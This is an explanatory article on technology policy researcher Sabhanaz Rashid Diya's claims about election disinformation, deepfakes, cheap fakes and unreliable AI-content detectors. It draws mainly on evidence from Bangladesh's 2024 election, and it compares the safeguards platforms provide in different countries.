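# Sabhanaz Rashid Diya on elections, platforms and generative AI in the Global South

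## Diya, her institute and Facebook in Bangladesh's January 2024 election

Sabhanaz Rashid Diya is a technology policy researcher who used to work at Meta, Facebook's owner. She founded and runs the Tech Global Institute, a Canada-based nonprofit that campaigns for fairer design and governance of technology in the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). From late 2023 she argued that technology companies protect elections better in some countries than in others, and that their responses to disinformation made with artificial intelligence (AI) suit Western countries better than South Asia. Much of the evidence for and against this argument comes from Bangladesh, which voted in January 2024 and again in February 2026.

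Facebook hired Diya as its public policy manager for Bangladesh. According to The Daily Star's *Facebook appoints Sabhanaz Rashid as public policy manager of Bangladesh*, the company introduced her to the telecommunications minister, Mustafa Jabbar, at the online meeting where it announced the appointment. She went on to head public policy for the country. According to her Oxford Internet Institute profile, her teams there handled government relations, content governance, privacy and transparency. She is also a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and has held a visiting fellowship at Oxford, according to George Mason University's *Bangladesh in Transition* (2025). Her criticism of how Meta treats Bangladesh is therefore informed by inside knowledge, but she is also judging an operation she once helped to run.

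Her institute has repeatedly argued that rules written for rich countries work poorly elsewhere. It told the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance that Global North frameworks and priorities still dominate the debate, according to CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance*. The Daily Star's list of her articles, *Sabhanaz Rashid Diya*, includes one from January 2024 in which she objected that Bangladesh's draft data protection law copied existing frameworks and missed local nuances.

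Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose, while misinformation is the same content spread without that intent. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. A deepfake is video, sound or an image that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A cheap fake is misleading content made without AI, such as a cut or slowed video or an old photograph presented as new. Election safeguards are the steps a platform takes to protect a vote, such as moderation, fact-checking, labels, advertising rules and contact with local groups.

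Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is Meta's term for networks that use fake accounts together to mislead people about who is behind them. In *Adversarial Threat Report*, Meta's quarterly account of the networks it has taken down, Franklin, Hundley and colleagues (2024) stress that their investigators look at behaviour, not content. A party that posts falsehoods openly under its own name therefore does not break Meta's rule against this behaviour, but a network can break it even if it posts nothing false.

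### The vote, the platform and the law

Bangladesh held its twelfth parliamentary election on 7 January 2024. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's Awami League sought a fourth consecutive term. Its main rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), and other opposition parties boycotted the vote because they feared rigging. The Awami League and its allies won almost every seat, according to Gulf Times' *Facebook removes accounts linked to Bangladesh ruling party*. The boycott makes it hard to judge how online deception affected the result, since most of it attacked the BNP, which voters could not choose. Such deception could still harm the people it named and the BNP's standing.

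Estimates of Facebook's reach in Bangladesh vary widely. The Business Standard's *Bangladesh's virtual political battles find new stage on rarely used Twitter* reports that 59.2 million of the country's 66.94 million internet users (88 per cent) were on Facebook in early 2023, compared with about one million on Twitter. 360info puts Facebook's share of the country's social media users at over 93 per cent, while Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) puts monthly use at over 55 per cent. On any of these figures, a party wanting to reach voters online would start with Facebook.

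Bangladeshi law offered little help to people attacked online and gave critics of the government reason to be careful. By September 2023, the authorities had opened 7,001 cases under the Digital Security Act of 2018 against 21,867 people, including 451 journalists, according to figures from the Centre for Governance Studies, a Bangladeshi think tank, cited by Global Voices. That month the government replaced the law with the Cyber Security Act, which civil society groups considered substantially the same. The new act criminalised online abuse, but according to The Daily Star's *Disinformation campaigns target women and minorities in Bangladesh*, the authorities often dismissed complaints from opposition figures and left victims to disprove claims about them. Facebook's own safeguards therefore mattered more than they would where courts are a realistic remedy.

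### The institute's two studies

In December 2023 the institute published "How Facebook Has Become a Political Battleground in Bangladesh". This summary relies on press reports, which give no sample size and no method beyond the use of Facebook data. According to Global Voices, the main conclusion was that both leading parties reached millions of people through social media, each with its own strategy. 360info reports that the Awami League emphasized progress and praised Hasina, while the BNP described democracy as under siege and urged its followers to resist. The Awami League, then the ruling party, had paid about $4,479 to promote 1,653 posts since 2022, 1,450 of them in 2023. At less than $3 a post, advertising can explain only a little of an audience in the millions.

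Much of the traffic came from pages whose owners were hard to identify. For The Daily Star's *Spin doctors go into overdrive ahead of polls*, journalists spent two months examining several hundred posts on dozens of pages, groups and messaging apps, and found that most of the administrators were unidentified. The institute's researchers later found pages that claimed to support one party while spreading the other's material. Of more than 700 pages that passed off their posts as published news, only 137 claimed a link to a party. The parties did not clarify who was behind the pages.

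It was just as hard to decide which sources were authoritative enough for a platform to send confused voters to. Forgers copied the "photo cards" (a picture with a headline or quotation) of three of the largest established newspapers to circulate invented praise for the election from the European Union, President Biden and the US ambassador, as Aman records in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*. News portals themselves ran old photographs of long queues as if they showed polling day. In September 2023 the news agency AFP had found articles praising government policy, some of them in reputable outlets, under the names of experts who in some cases may not exist. The Election Commission had its own channel to Meta and asked the company to remove disinformation, according to BenarNews' *Bangladesh polls body asks Facebook's parent to remove 'disinformation' in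 election run-up* (2023). But the opposition expected the vote it was running to be rigged, and half the country's political spectrum would not have accepted it as a neutral authority.

The institute's second study, "From homophobia to assault: The gendered landscape of Bangladesh's political disinformation", is better documented publicly. It appeared on 11 June 2024, although the English-language press was still reporting it as news in May 2025. Prothom Alo's *Women politicians attacked more on Facebook* (2024) describes the method. The researchers gathered public posts from a range of Facebook pages and groups, and the reactions to them, up to 15 January 2024. The monthly trends they report go back at least to February 2023. They classed 1,400 of about 25,000 posts as gendered attacks. About 70 per cent of these attacks were sexual, such as calling a woman a sex worker. About 19 per cent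 targeted religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and 10 per cent targeted behaviour such as drinking or staying out late.

Fifty-one people, including politicians, journalists and activists, suffered a total of 1,887 such attacks. Women in the BNP were targeted ten times as often as women in the Awami League. Two BNP politicians, Shama Obaid and Rumeen Farhana, appeared in 345 posts. More than 150 posts targeted two granddaughters of the BNP's chairperson, Khaleda Zia, neither of whom was active in politics. Hasina was the target of 45 attacks, but the researchers also counted 223 instances that portrayed her favourably. Attacks on men usually questioned their masculinity, and around 200 posts concerned Tarique Rahman, the BNP's acting chairman. Toma, writing for the Bangladeshi research group Dismislab, describes homophobic campaigns against the Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus and several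 dissenting journalists, and taunts that the US ambassador, Peter Haas, was not "manly enough".

The Daily Star reported that 93 per cent of the targeted attacks were against people outside the Awami League. This fits the view that somebody was deliberately using gendered abuse against the opposition, but the figure depends on which pages the researchers chose to follow, and press accounts do not list them. The timing of the posts is better evidence of organisation. About 300 identical posts went up across different pages and groups, sometimes within seconds of each other.

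The researchers also argued that methods from the Global North, which lean on English word lists and American case law, fit this material poorly. The automatic keyword filters they tried failed on Bengali and on "Banglish", the everyday mixture of Bengali and English, so they built their own growing list of harmful terms, which experts checked and the researchers tested and revised over several rounds. Some of these words are harmless by themselves. *Shamakami* means homosexual, but on political pages people use it to feminise and shame an opponent. Fowzia Afroz, the institute's chief of staff, speaking for the study, told Prothom Alo that abusers put stars or slashes between the letters of a slur, and that Facebook's software then fails to recognise it. She and her colleagues also faulted a Facebook rule that treats politicians as public figures open to harsh criticism without distinguishing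 between men and women.

This is persuasive about vocabulary and context but less so about the categories of abuse, since those in the study (doxing, trolling, misuse of intimate photographs, sexual harassment) are mostly the ones a moderator in California would list. The press accounts also do not include how many of the 1,400 posts a standard tool would have missed, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

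### What came out after the vote

On 29 May 2024, nearly five months after the election, Meta disclosed that it had removed 50 Facebook accounts and 98 pages in Bangladesh for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Some of the pages posed as fictitious news outlets and others used the names of real ones. A few had the BNP's name in their titles but posted against the party. Franklin and colleagues traced the network to "individuals associated with" the Awami League and the Centre for Research and Information, the party's research wing. About 3.4 million accounts followed at least one of the pages, though the operators had spent only about $60 on advertisements.

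The follower count is unusually high for the report, in which the networks that Meta traced to China, Croatia, Iran and Israel had at most about 2,700 page followers each. Meta took credit for catching many campaigns before they found an audience, but it did not catch the one in Bangladesh early. Pages had imitated Bangladeshi news outlets before. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* (2018) reports that Facebook suspended nine such pages ahead of the December 2018 election, most of them a few weeks old and with only a few hundred followers. Follower counts do not measure how many people were persuaded, and some of the followers may have been fake.

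TikTok's disclosure is harder to use. Global Voices reports that the company removed 2,358 accounts run from Bangladesh, whose operators cycled through invented personas to amplify "pro-party narratives" in Bengali. TikTok did not name the people behind them, and Global Voices does not say which party they favoured, so the figure is evidence of organised deception but not that one side did most of it. TikTok's *Strengthening our approach to countering influence attempts* (2024) reports that the company removed 3,001 accounts worldwide in the first four months of that year. If that total includes the Bangladeshi accounts, they make up more than three quarters of it, yet the company's announcement gave Indonesia and the United Kingdom as examples.

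The most detailed evidence came from Dismislab. In June 2024 one of its researchers noticed a comment about a fair "upcoming" election under a news post on colour printers. Aman, Das and Abrar report in *A coordinated political bot network on Facebook exposed* that they searched for the wording of the comments under that post, found 196 other posts with similar comments, and collected 35,930 comments in all. They kept the 21,221 comments whose text appeared more than ten times. These used 474 distinct texts and came from 1,369 profiles. Of the texts, 86 per cent attacked the BNP and the rest praised the government and the Election Commission or called for a peaceful vote.

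The network's mistakes suggest that its operators used software to pick posts by keyword, including "EC", short for Election Commission. In Bengali script, those letters also appear inside words such as "ICC", "crisis" and "Raisi", so the accounts left political comments under news about cricket and the death of Iran's president. Aman and colleagues admit that they have no direct proof of automation, and their search would have missed comments that did not match. Still, accounts were posting outdated election slogans in June, weeks after Meta had announced its clean-up.

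The Awami League's Web Team rejected Meta's findings, saying that Meta had "failed to substantiate" the link to the party. It also asked whether money explained the company's lack of objectivity, noting that the BNP's media page had spent $9,751 on advertisements in a year, the most of any declared political page. UNB (2024) reported the charge along with complaints that Meta had not acted on misleading posts on the BNP's own pages. The first objection has some force, because Meta stated the link in a single sentence and did not lay out its evidence. The suggestion about money is weak, because under ten thousand dollars is a trivial sum for Meta, and in the same report the company also exposed a network tied to the youth wing of Croatia's ruling party. The BNP's posts may well have been false, and Aman found both camps spreading fabrications. But a party posting under its own name is not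 coordinated inauthentic behaviour, so Meta's removals cannot show which side lied more.

Together with the institute's work, these disclosures confirm that organised networks posed as news outlets and ordinary citizens, and that the two best-documented networks worked for the ruling party. Meta drew the second conclusion from internal account data, and Dismislab drew it from public comments. None of this work compared Bangladesh with a Western election, so it does not yet support Diya's claim that protection is uneven.

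Very little of this activity needed AI. Meta's entry on Bangladesh mentions none, although elsewhere in the report Franklin and colleagues point out AI-generated profile photographs, comments and posters. In his review of the election, Aman found mostly old videos, forged quotations and false notices of withdrawal, and judged that AI-made disinformation was not widespread, apart from two deepfake videos of candidates. The institute found deepfakes among the gendered attacks, but press accounts do not give the proportion and mostly describe insults and rumours. The fake profiles Dismislab found were cruder still, with 111 of them sharing just 20 photographs. Naeemul Hassan, a researcher at the University of Maryland who reviewed Dismislab's investigation, expected AI to give every account in such networks a different face, which would remove one of the signs that exposed this one.

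## December 2023 to September 2024: deepfakes, cheap fakes and unreliable detectors

Few deepfakes appeared in Bangladesh's January 2024 campaign, but they attracted attention abroad and gave Diya an international audience. In December 2023 the Financial Times published Parkin's *Deepfakes for $24 a month*, which quoted her at length. Parkin wrote that pro-government outlets and influencers had been promoting AI-made disinformation for months, and described three videos.

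### The videos

In September 2023 BD Politico, an online news outlet, posted a clip on X in which a studio anchor for "World News" accused American diplomats of interfering in the election and blamed them for political violence. The anchor was "Edward", a stock avatar from HeyGen, a Los Angeles company that sells such clips from $24 a month. The avatar also appears in HeyGen's promotional material, so it could be identified without forensic software. X, BD Politico and HeyGen did not respond to Parkin's questions.

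A video on Facebook appeared to show Tarique Rahman, the BNP's exiled leader, suggesting that his party "keep quiet" about Gaza to avoid displeasing the United States. Sympathy for the Palestinians is strong in Bangladesh, and such a position could have ruined him. Parkin does not name the page that posted the video. Diya's institute and WITNESS, a nonprofit that helps people use technology to defend human rights, both judged it likely to be AI-generated. AKM Wahiduzzaman, a BNP official and so not a neutral source, told Parkin that the party had asked Meta to take down such material and that "most of the time they don't bother to reply". Meta removed this video only after Parkin asked for comment.

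The third video showed Rashed Iqbal Khan, who led the BNP's youth wing, giving his age as 47. Its maker used D-ID, a video platform based in Tel Aviv. Diya's institute called the video an effort to discredit him. D-ID said it was taking steps to block the user for breaking its terms. Parkin does not identify the user.

All three videos favoured the government, but other deepfakes did not. The fact-checking outlet BOOM also debunked one in which the head of Dhaka's detective branch seemed to criticise Sheikh Hasina and call for a boycott of the vote.

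Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, who runs the Bangladeshi media research firm Digitally Right, told Parkin that AI-made disinformation was "still at an experimentation level" and that most false material was made with ordinary photo and video editors. He worried that AI-made disinformation could be mass-produced. He added that a platform's attention to a country depends on its importance as a market, a complaint similar to Diya's.

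The deepfakes closest to the vote targeted two independent candidates, both women. In *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, Raso examined a polling-day video in which Abdullah Nahid Nigar, a candidate in Gaibandha-1, seemed to withdraw and endorse her Jatiya Party rival. Somebody had animated a photograph from her Facebook profile. The lips did not match the words, and the voice did not sound like hers. The video appeared on a page with four likes pretending to be Nigar's, and on another called Gaibandha Gazette, where commenters believed the news and welcomed it. Nigar posted warnings on her own pages. The impostor page was gone by the time Raso looked for it, but he does not say who removed it.

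A very similar video appeared to show Beauty Begum withdrawing in Bogura-2. Aman found that the page behind it and Gaibandha Gazette had launched on the same day, which suggests a common author. Nigar won her seat. BOOM dates both videos to the eve of the poll and reports that Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes. Nobody can establish whether the video caused her defeat. Forgers did not need AI to announce false withdrawals. Elsewhere they used a fake account and doctored news graphics, and one candidate said that hackers had used his own account to do the same.

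### The liar's dividend

Diya told Parkin that she was more worried about politicians using the possibility of deepfakes to discredit true but uncomfortable information than about the fakes themselves. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Because everyone knows that fakes exist, a person can benefit by dismissing a genuine recording as fake.

Her quoted remarks together form an argument. Once voters know that software can forge a voice or a face, a politician caught on a genuine recording can say "This is deepfake" and lose nothing by it. Proving otherwise takes an original file, a witness or a forensic test, and Diya had told Parkin that reliable tests were lacking, above all for languages other than English. The politician only needs to "sow a sense of confusion". If this happens often, people can no longer agree on which recordings are genuine. The argument does not depend on there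 being many deepfakes, so the small number in Bangladesh is not evidence against it.

Parkin gives an example from India. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in the state of Tamil Nadu, released a 26-second recording in which the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan of a rival party, seemed to accuse his own colleagues of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the recording "fabricated" and "machine-generated". Annamalai then released a longer and clearer clip in which the minister seemed to praise the BJP.

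Parkin writes that fact-checkers dismissed the minister's denial, but Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) reports more mixed evidence. WITNESS arranged three independent analyses for the outlet, and all three found the longer clip authentic. On the recording about the money, one company could not decide and another called it "very likely fake". A university team in Naples found that the opening matched Thiagarajan's voice but the rest diverged from it, perhaps because of noise.

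So Thiagarajan may have been telling the truth about the more damaging clip, which makes the case a poor example of a successful lie. But it does support Diya's argument about proof, because if three specialist teams cannot determine whether a noisy recording is authentic, a denial will go unrefuted whether or not it is honest.

Her claim that this danger is *greater* than that of the fakes is harder to assess. Assessing it would require some measure of how often false denials succeed and how often fakes deceive, and she offered neither. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* draws on two years of suspected fakes that journalists and activists sent in for analysis. It describes an increase in false claims that real media is AI-generated, but gives no count.

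### Cheap fakes

In February 2024, a month after the vote, Diya shifted her emphasis again in *Political cheap fakes are a blind spot for platforms*, an opinion piece for the news site Context. She thought generative AI might not greatly affect that year's elections in the "global majority", a term for much the same countries as the Global South. The piece opened with two cases that had made headlines and suggested that it would: a fake audio message from President Biden during the New Hampshire primary, and a campaign speech that Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, reportedly gave through a cloned voice.

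Diya argued that voters in the Global South mostly face cheap fakes, which take little skill or computing power to make and so circulate in much greater numbers than deepfakes. They do the most harm where digital literacy is low, the press is not free and many people use only American platforms online. Her figures came from Bangladesh, where cheap fakes accounted for nearly half of the false content around the election and deepfakes for less than 2 per cent.

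She names no source, but the numbers match those of Fact Watch (2024), a Bangladeshi fact-checking group. Its researchers collected 200 fact-checks published between 15 November 2023 and election day, and reduced them to 157 distinct items. Altered videos or images made up 43.9 per cent of the techniques used, and three items (1.9 per cent) were deepfakes. If this was her source, she understated the share of cheap fakes, which rises to about two thirds when it includes clips taken out of context and manipulated soundtracks, as her definition does.

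These are shares of what fact-checkers chose to debunk, not of what people saw. The researchers mention fake recordings of politicians' phone calls that fact-checkers left alone because few people had shared them. Fake audio is also hard to spot. Their figures show that false claims targeted both the government and the opposition. More than 43 per cent of the items targeted government bodies, 24 per cent the Awami League and almost 22 per cent the opposition parties, even though the best-documented Facebook networks worked for the ruling party.

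The "blind spot" in Diya's title is in the platforms' rules. By her account, Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only deepfakes, TikTok's covered only AI-made content, and YouTube removed doctored material if it risked "egregious harm". Platforms replied that other policies dealt with cheap fakes, but she thought this patchwork left enforcement inconsistent and arbitrary. Her examples included a sex video said to show a Malaysian minister, which she describes as debunked, and a misleading video of clashes with police that Imran Khan released after his arrest. Meta was planning labels and invisible watermarks for AI content, but no platform planned anything similar for other kinds of manipulation. Most labels were in English, and she doubted a label would calm viewers who already believed the message.

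She asked the platforms for three changes:

- Rules should turn on the harm that content does, whatever technology its maker used.
- Labels and watermarks should not expose the identity of the person who made the content, who may be a dissident under an authoritarian government.
- Platforms should weigh the particular risks to Global Majority countries when they write policy.

The case for a rule based on harm is strong, since a false withdrawal notice harms the voters it deceives just as much if the forger used Photoshop instead of AI. YouTube's rule, as Diya describes it, was already based on harm. But such a rule requires more judgement. A moderator can apply a ban on AI-made content without knowing much about Gaibandha, whereas deciding whether a clipped speech is satire or incitement takes the local knowledge that Diya says platforms lack. Without more staff who have that knowledge,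 her rule could be as arbitrary as the ones she criticises.

Her essay is mostly consistent with what she had said in December. One argument is about which fakes are common and the other is about how the idea of deepfakes affects trust, but both play down the deepfakes themselves. The tone differs, however, as her December phrase "onslaught of AI misinformation" is hard to square with a figure below 2 per cent two months later. She also does not address how every public warning about deepfakes, including hers, makes a false denial a little more believable.

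### How detectors work and why they fail

A detector is software that estimates whether AI made or altered a piece of media. Its developers collect real and fake clips and train a model to tell them apart. Speech detectors often use a large pretrained model to turn each clip into a list of numbers, and a small classifier learns which patterns in those numbers go with the fakes. The detector gives each clip a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold set by the developer or user. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real clips.

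The model learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be what makes a clip deceptive. *AUDDT* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing speech detectors, reports that one detector labelled 82 per cent of genuine recordings as fake after enhancement software had cleaned them up. The detector had apparently learned to spot traces of audio processing, which many genuine recordings also contain.

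In September 2024, WIRED's *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* described how this problem affects elections. Sam Gregory of WITNESS told the magazine that most tools reach 85 to 90 per cent confidence at best, and do far worse on material from places like Bangladesh or Senegal. Developers had favoured American-accented English and faces common in the West. They had also trained their tools on high-quality media, but Richard Ngamita, founder of the African civic technology group Thraets, pointed out that many people use cheap phones that take poor pictures. Background noise or compression by social media apps can also make a detector mistake real media for fake, or fake media for real.

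The evidence for these causes is uneven. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested free and commercial detectors on a collection of suspected deepfakes, in 52 languages, that people had flagged during 2024. No commercial tool reached 90 per cent accuracy. Speech detectors that the researchers had retrained on part of the collection were about 7 per cent less accurate on other languages than on English. Background music reduced their accuracy more, by about 18 per cent. However, the language figure pools all languages other than English, so it could hide a much worse result for Bengali.

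The evidence that detectors do worse on darker skin is weaker. Chandra and colleagues found no significant effect of skin colour on image detectors, but they note that the detectors did so badly overall that a difference might not show. In one WITNESS case, experts judged that darker skin combined with compression might mislead the tools on a video of a former president of Ghana. WITNESS reports that, across all its cases, some of the most advanced tools failed or gave unreliable results 36 per cent of the time.

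### False positives and inflated counts

In the WIRED article, Diya mainly discussed false positives, where a tool flags real content as AI-made. She gave the example of off-the-shelf text detectors, which tend to mistake the English of non-native writers for machine output. She saw "a huge risk in terms of inflating those kinds of numbers", because legislators might then crack down on a largely imaginary problem.

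The table shows how large the inflation can be in a hypothetical campaign where 200 of the 10,000 clips in circulation (2 per cent) are AI-made. It compares a fairly good detector with a poor one.

| | Catches 90% of AI clips, wrongly flags 10% of real ones | Catches 70% of AI clips, wrongly flags 30% of real ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made clips flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Real clips flagged | 980 | 2,940 |
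| Total flagged | 1,160 | 3,080 |
| Share of flagged clips that are AI-made | 15.5% | 4.5% |

Counting every flagged clip as AI-made would give an AI share of 11.6 per cent, or 30.8 per cent with the poor detector. Real clips so outnumber AI-made ones that even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. For the better detector, this gives the correct share of (11.6 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 2 per cent. But the correction requires error rates for the material being tested. If a vendor measured rates of 90 and 10 per cent on English material, but the rates on Bengali material are 70 and 30 per cent, using the vendor's rates gives (30.8 − 10) ÷ 80, or 26 per cent.

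The problem is much smaller for a fact-checker who tests only suspicious clips. If half of the 10,000 clips were AI-made, nine in ten of the better detector's flags would be correct. Diya's warning therefore applies mostly to bulk scanning by platforms, or by researchers who want a headline number. The WIRED article cites no law that rested on an inflated count, and Fact Watch's three deepfakes came from fact-checkers' published reports. Still, a single false positive can matter a great deal when a politician falsely claims that a genuine recording is fake, because it gives the claim technical support.

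Groups without good detection tools send clips elsewhere for analysis, as Ngamita's team does with a European university. Diya told WIRED that a confident answer takes "at least a few weeks", by which time the damage is done. She also said she thought the enthusiasm for detection was drawing money away from newsrooms and civil society groups that build public trust. This view follows from her essay on cheap fakes, since an AI detector is little use against an old photograph with a new caption. Detection is still needed, however, and her own institute had to give an expert opinion on the Tarique Rahman video.

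### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Laboratory results for South Asian languages have improved since then, mostly because researchers have built the missing data sets. But none of the tests shows that the tools available to journalists work as well on Bengali as on English.

The clearest evidence that language itself matters comes from *SpeechFake* (2025), which trained detectors on English and Chinese and tested them in 46 languages, using only speech generators seen in training. Performance dropped on unfamiliar languages, notably Hindi but also French. With longer training, a detector built on a multilingual speech model did well on most of them. *BabelFake* (2026) found no language consistently harder than the others, but it covered only five European ones. Detectors seem to struggle because a language is unfamiliar, which better data can fix.

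Samu, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot to Zero-Lies*, tested general-purpose audio models on about 25,000 real and synthetic Bengali clips. Without further training, the best model was right 53.8 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Most of these models were built for tasks such as speech recognition, so this result is weak evidence about commercial detectors. After training on Bengali fakes, the best model reached 79 per cent. It caught nearly every fake, but about a third of the clips it flagged were real and, judging by its scores, it also wrongly flagged about a third of the real clips. On the imaginary 10,000 clips, it would flag some 3,550, about 199 of them correctly.

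Rai, Kumar J and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection*, found the opposite weakness in a detector for Indian languages. When they trained it on fakes from one speech generator, it caught 7 per cent of the fakes from two generators not used in training. Training on four generators raised this to 51 per cent, with false alarms on under 1 per cent of real speech. On the same 10,000 clips, it would raise about 190 flags, a little over half of them correct, and miss nearly half of the fakes. Its failures came from new generators, a problem English detectors share, and more recordings in Bengali or Hindi would not by themselves fix it.

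Researchers disagree on what counts as a fake. Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, report that detectors trained mainly on English often mistake Hindi fakes for real speech, and that a model they built for Indian languages does better. Their fakes are genuine recordings passed through a neural codec, software that compresses and rebuilds speech without changing the words or the speaker. *AUDDT* treats such speech as real. A detector that labels these recordings real fails the first paper's test but may be giving the answer a journalist would want.

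Tests on other media are more limited. *Hindi audio-video-Deepfake (HAV-DF)* (2024) reports that existing detectors were less accurate on its Hindi videos than on two standard collections, but the fakes also differed, so language alone may not explain the gap. *AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) notes that research on detecting AI-written Urdu text remains limited.

For *Deepfakes in the Global South* (2026), Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues held workshops with 49 journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers and others in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. Participants said platform moderation failed systematically in South Asian languages, and they preferred locally run responses to technical fixes designed elsewhere, much as Diya had argued in WIRED.

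Watermarks avoid the language problem because the generator embeds a hidden signal that software can read whatever language the speaker uses. According to The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI*, Dismislab used Google's watermark, SynthID, to identify AI-made clips before the February 2026 election. SynthID works only on content from some of Google's tools, so Dismislab still needed detectors that return probabilities for other clips.

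## The 2024 election year: platform readiness and uneven safeguards

More than 50 countries were due to vote in 2024. In January, just after Bangladesh's election, Diya said in Context's *Are social media platforms ready for record elections in 2024?* (2024) that things had got worse for many of them since the last round of elections. She argued that the people who abuse platforms had become more sophisticated, while the resources to tackle them had not increased. She also said that mass layoffs had changed companies' priorities, and that complying with a large volume of new regulation took up the remaining staff, leaving too few people to deal with election problems before they spread. She expected countries in the Global South to suffer disproportionately because they generally get fewer resources from technology companies to begin with.

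She offered no evidence in the article for the first step of her argument. Deceptive networks in Bangladesh had certainly gained followers since 2018, but the one that Dismislab exposed made crude mistakes, which suggests that these operations had grown in size more than in skill.

### Layoffs and new laws

The evidence on layoffs is better, but the best-known figure does not isolate trust and safety teams, the staff who write and enforce the rules on harmful content. Free Press (2023), an American nonprofit that campaigns on media and technology, counted 17 policies against hate and disinformation that Meta, Twitter (now X) and YouTube had dropped, and more than 40,000 layoffs among employees and contractors in all kinds of jobs. It says only that many of these layoffs fell on trust and safety teams.

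Company-wide layoffs account for nearly all of the total. Fortune (2023) lists 12,000 at Alphabet, which owns YouTube, 11,000 at Meta and 4,000 at Twitter, and Media Matters records another 10,000 at Meta in March 2023, for a sum of 37,000. The known cuts to safety staff are far smaller. Counter Extremism Project's *Big Tech Companies Cut Ethics And Safety Staff Following Section 230 Ruling* reports that Meta cut 200 content moderation jobs and at least 100 similar posts at Instagram, Twitter laid off 15 per cent of its trust and safety staff, and Alphabet cut a third of the staff who identified misinformation and radicalisation. Madung's *Platforms, Promises and Politics* (2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, reports that Meta also laid off more than 180 content moderators at its hub in Kenya. The Kenyan layoffs most directly support Diya's view that poorer countries lost out.

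Meta told Madung that around 40,000 people worldwide worked on safety and security, more than in 2020. In an earlier announcement about state elections in India, Meta had given the number as over 40,000, including more than 15,000 content reviewers working in 70 languages. So the total may have grown since 2020 and then levelled off, which would contradict Diya if she was comparing 2024 with 2020. Meta did not say how many worked on any one country.

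The claim about regulation is plausible but hard to check. Diya knew from her time at Meta how much work a new law creates, but none of the published figures show staff moving from elections to compliance, and a company could hire for both. There is better evidence that regulation leads platforms to give more protection to the places that have it. XYZ's *Meta's fact-checking U-turn* attributes the survival of Meta's fact-checking in Europe largely to pressure from the European Union (EU). That would leave countries without such laws worse off, as Diya argued, but it also suggests that the right law could help them.

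### Election measures in 27 countries

Madung's study comes closest to comparing safeguards across countries. He and his colleagues built a database of the announcements platforms had made before and during elections in 27 countries since 2016. Meta had made 96 announcements covering 19 countries, and TikTok had made 21 covering ten. North America and Europe together consistently received the most, with surges around American elections, and African countries received the fewest.

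In North America and Europe, platforms announced more rules on political advertising, more promotion of authoritative information and more digital literacy programmes. In countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, they concentrated on fact-checking, meetings with local groups and updates to moderation policy. Meta's announcements on election misinformation for Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia were nearly identical. In Brazil, researchers found that TikTok had translated parts of its American policy into Portuguese, including a reference to postal voting, which Brazil does not have.

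In 2023 the five platforms that Madung lists made only 19 announcements, although more than 30 countries held general elections. That put the year on course for the lowest total since 2017. The lack of a US national election does not explain the fall, because 2019 and 2021 had none either.

However, announcements are only promises, and a country that receives many of them may still get little protection. The totals also do not account for how often each country votes. The study therefore supports Diya on where companies direct their public attention, but cannot show how well they protected any particular vote. Companies could settle the matter by publishing what they spend in each country. Only Nigeria and Germany received specific disclosures, and when Madung told Meta that its answers about investment looked identical from country to country, the company repeated the same statement.

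The companies' replies to Context were no more specific. YouTube said its elections teams monitored developments in real time and dealt with risky trends before they grew. Meta described a "comprehensive strategy" of removing hate speech and incitement, reducing misinformation, making political advertising more transparent and working with authorities on content that breaks local law. X and TikTok did not respond.

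Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury argues that platforms give a country attention according to its importance as a market, which is an alternative to a simple division between North and South. If he is right, large countries in the Global South should do fairly well, and India did receive more attention. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that Meta set up an operations centre for India's 2024 election and helped to launch a WhatsApp helpline for suspected AI fakes. But Bangladesh has tens of millions of Facebook users, so a large audience is evidently not enough to secure this attention, and advertising revenue may matter more.

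Campaigners agree with much of this diagnosis. The Global Coalition for Tech Justice asked companies for election plans "proportionate to risk of harm, not market size", according to Open Government Partnership's *Five Asks from Global Coalition for Tech Justice to Big Tech Companies*. ARTICLE 19's *Seven priorities for online platforms during elections* finds that platforms consult local groups least in countries they do not consider strategically important.

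South Africa also got a good deal of attention from the platforms, although it is a smaller market than India. Its electoral commission agreed direct channels with Meta, Google and TikTok for reporting false content, according to Van Damme's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* (2025). Having an organised electoral authority that the companies trust may therefore also help a country get attention. However, attention does not guarantee protection. Human Rights Watch cites a Washington Post report that Meta failed to stop hate speech and incitement before a 2020 riot in Delhi in which at least 53 people died.

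### Rules on political advertisements

Diya had made a more specific complaint to the Financial Times in December 2023. Google and Meta had just announced that campaigns would have to disclose digitally altered political advertisements. Google also planned to label these advertisements, and Meta barred political advertisers from using its generative AI products. According to Parkin, Diya said such rules would have little effect in countries such as Bangladesh, where advertisements are a smaller part of political communication. She called the solutions "very western-centric" and said platforms "are not taking this as seriously in other parts of the world".

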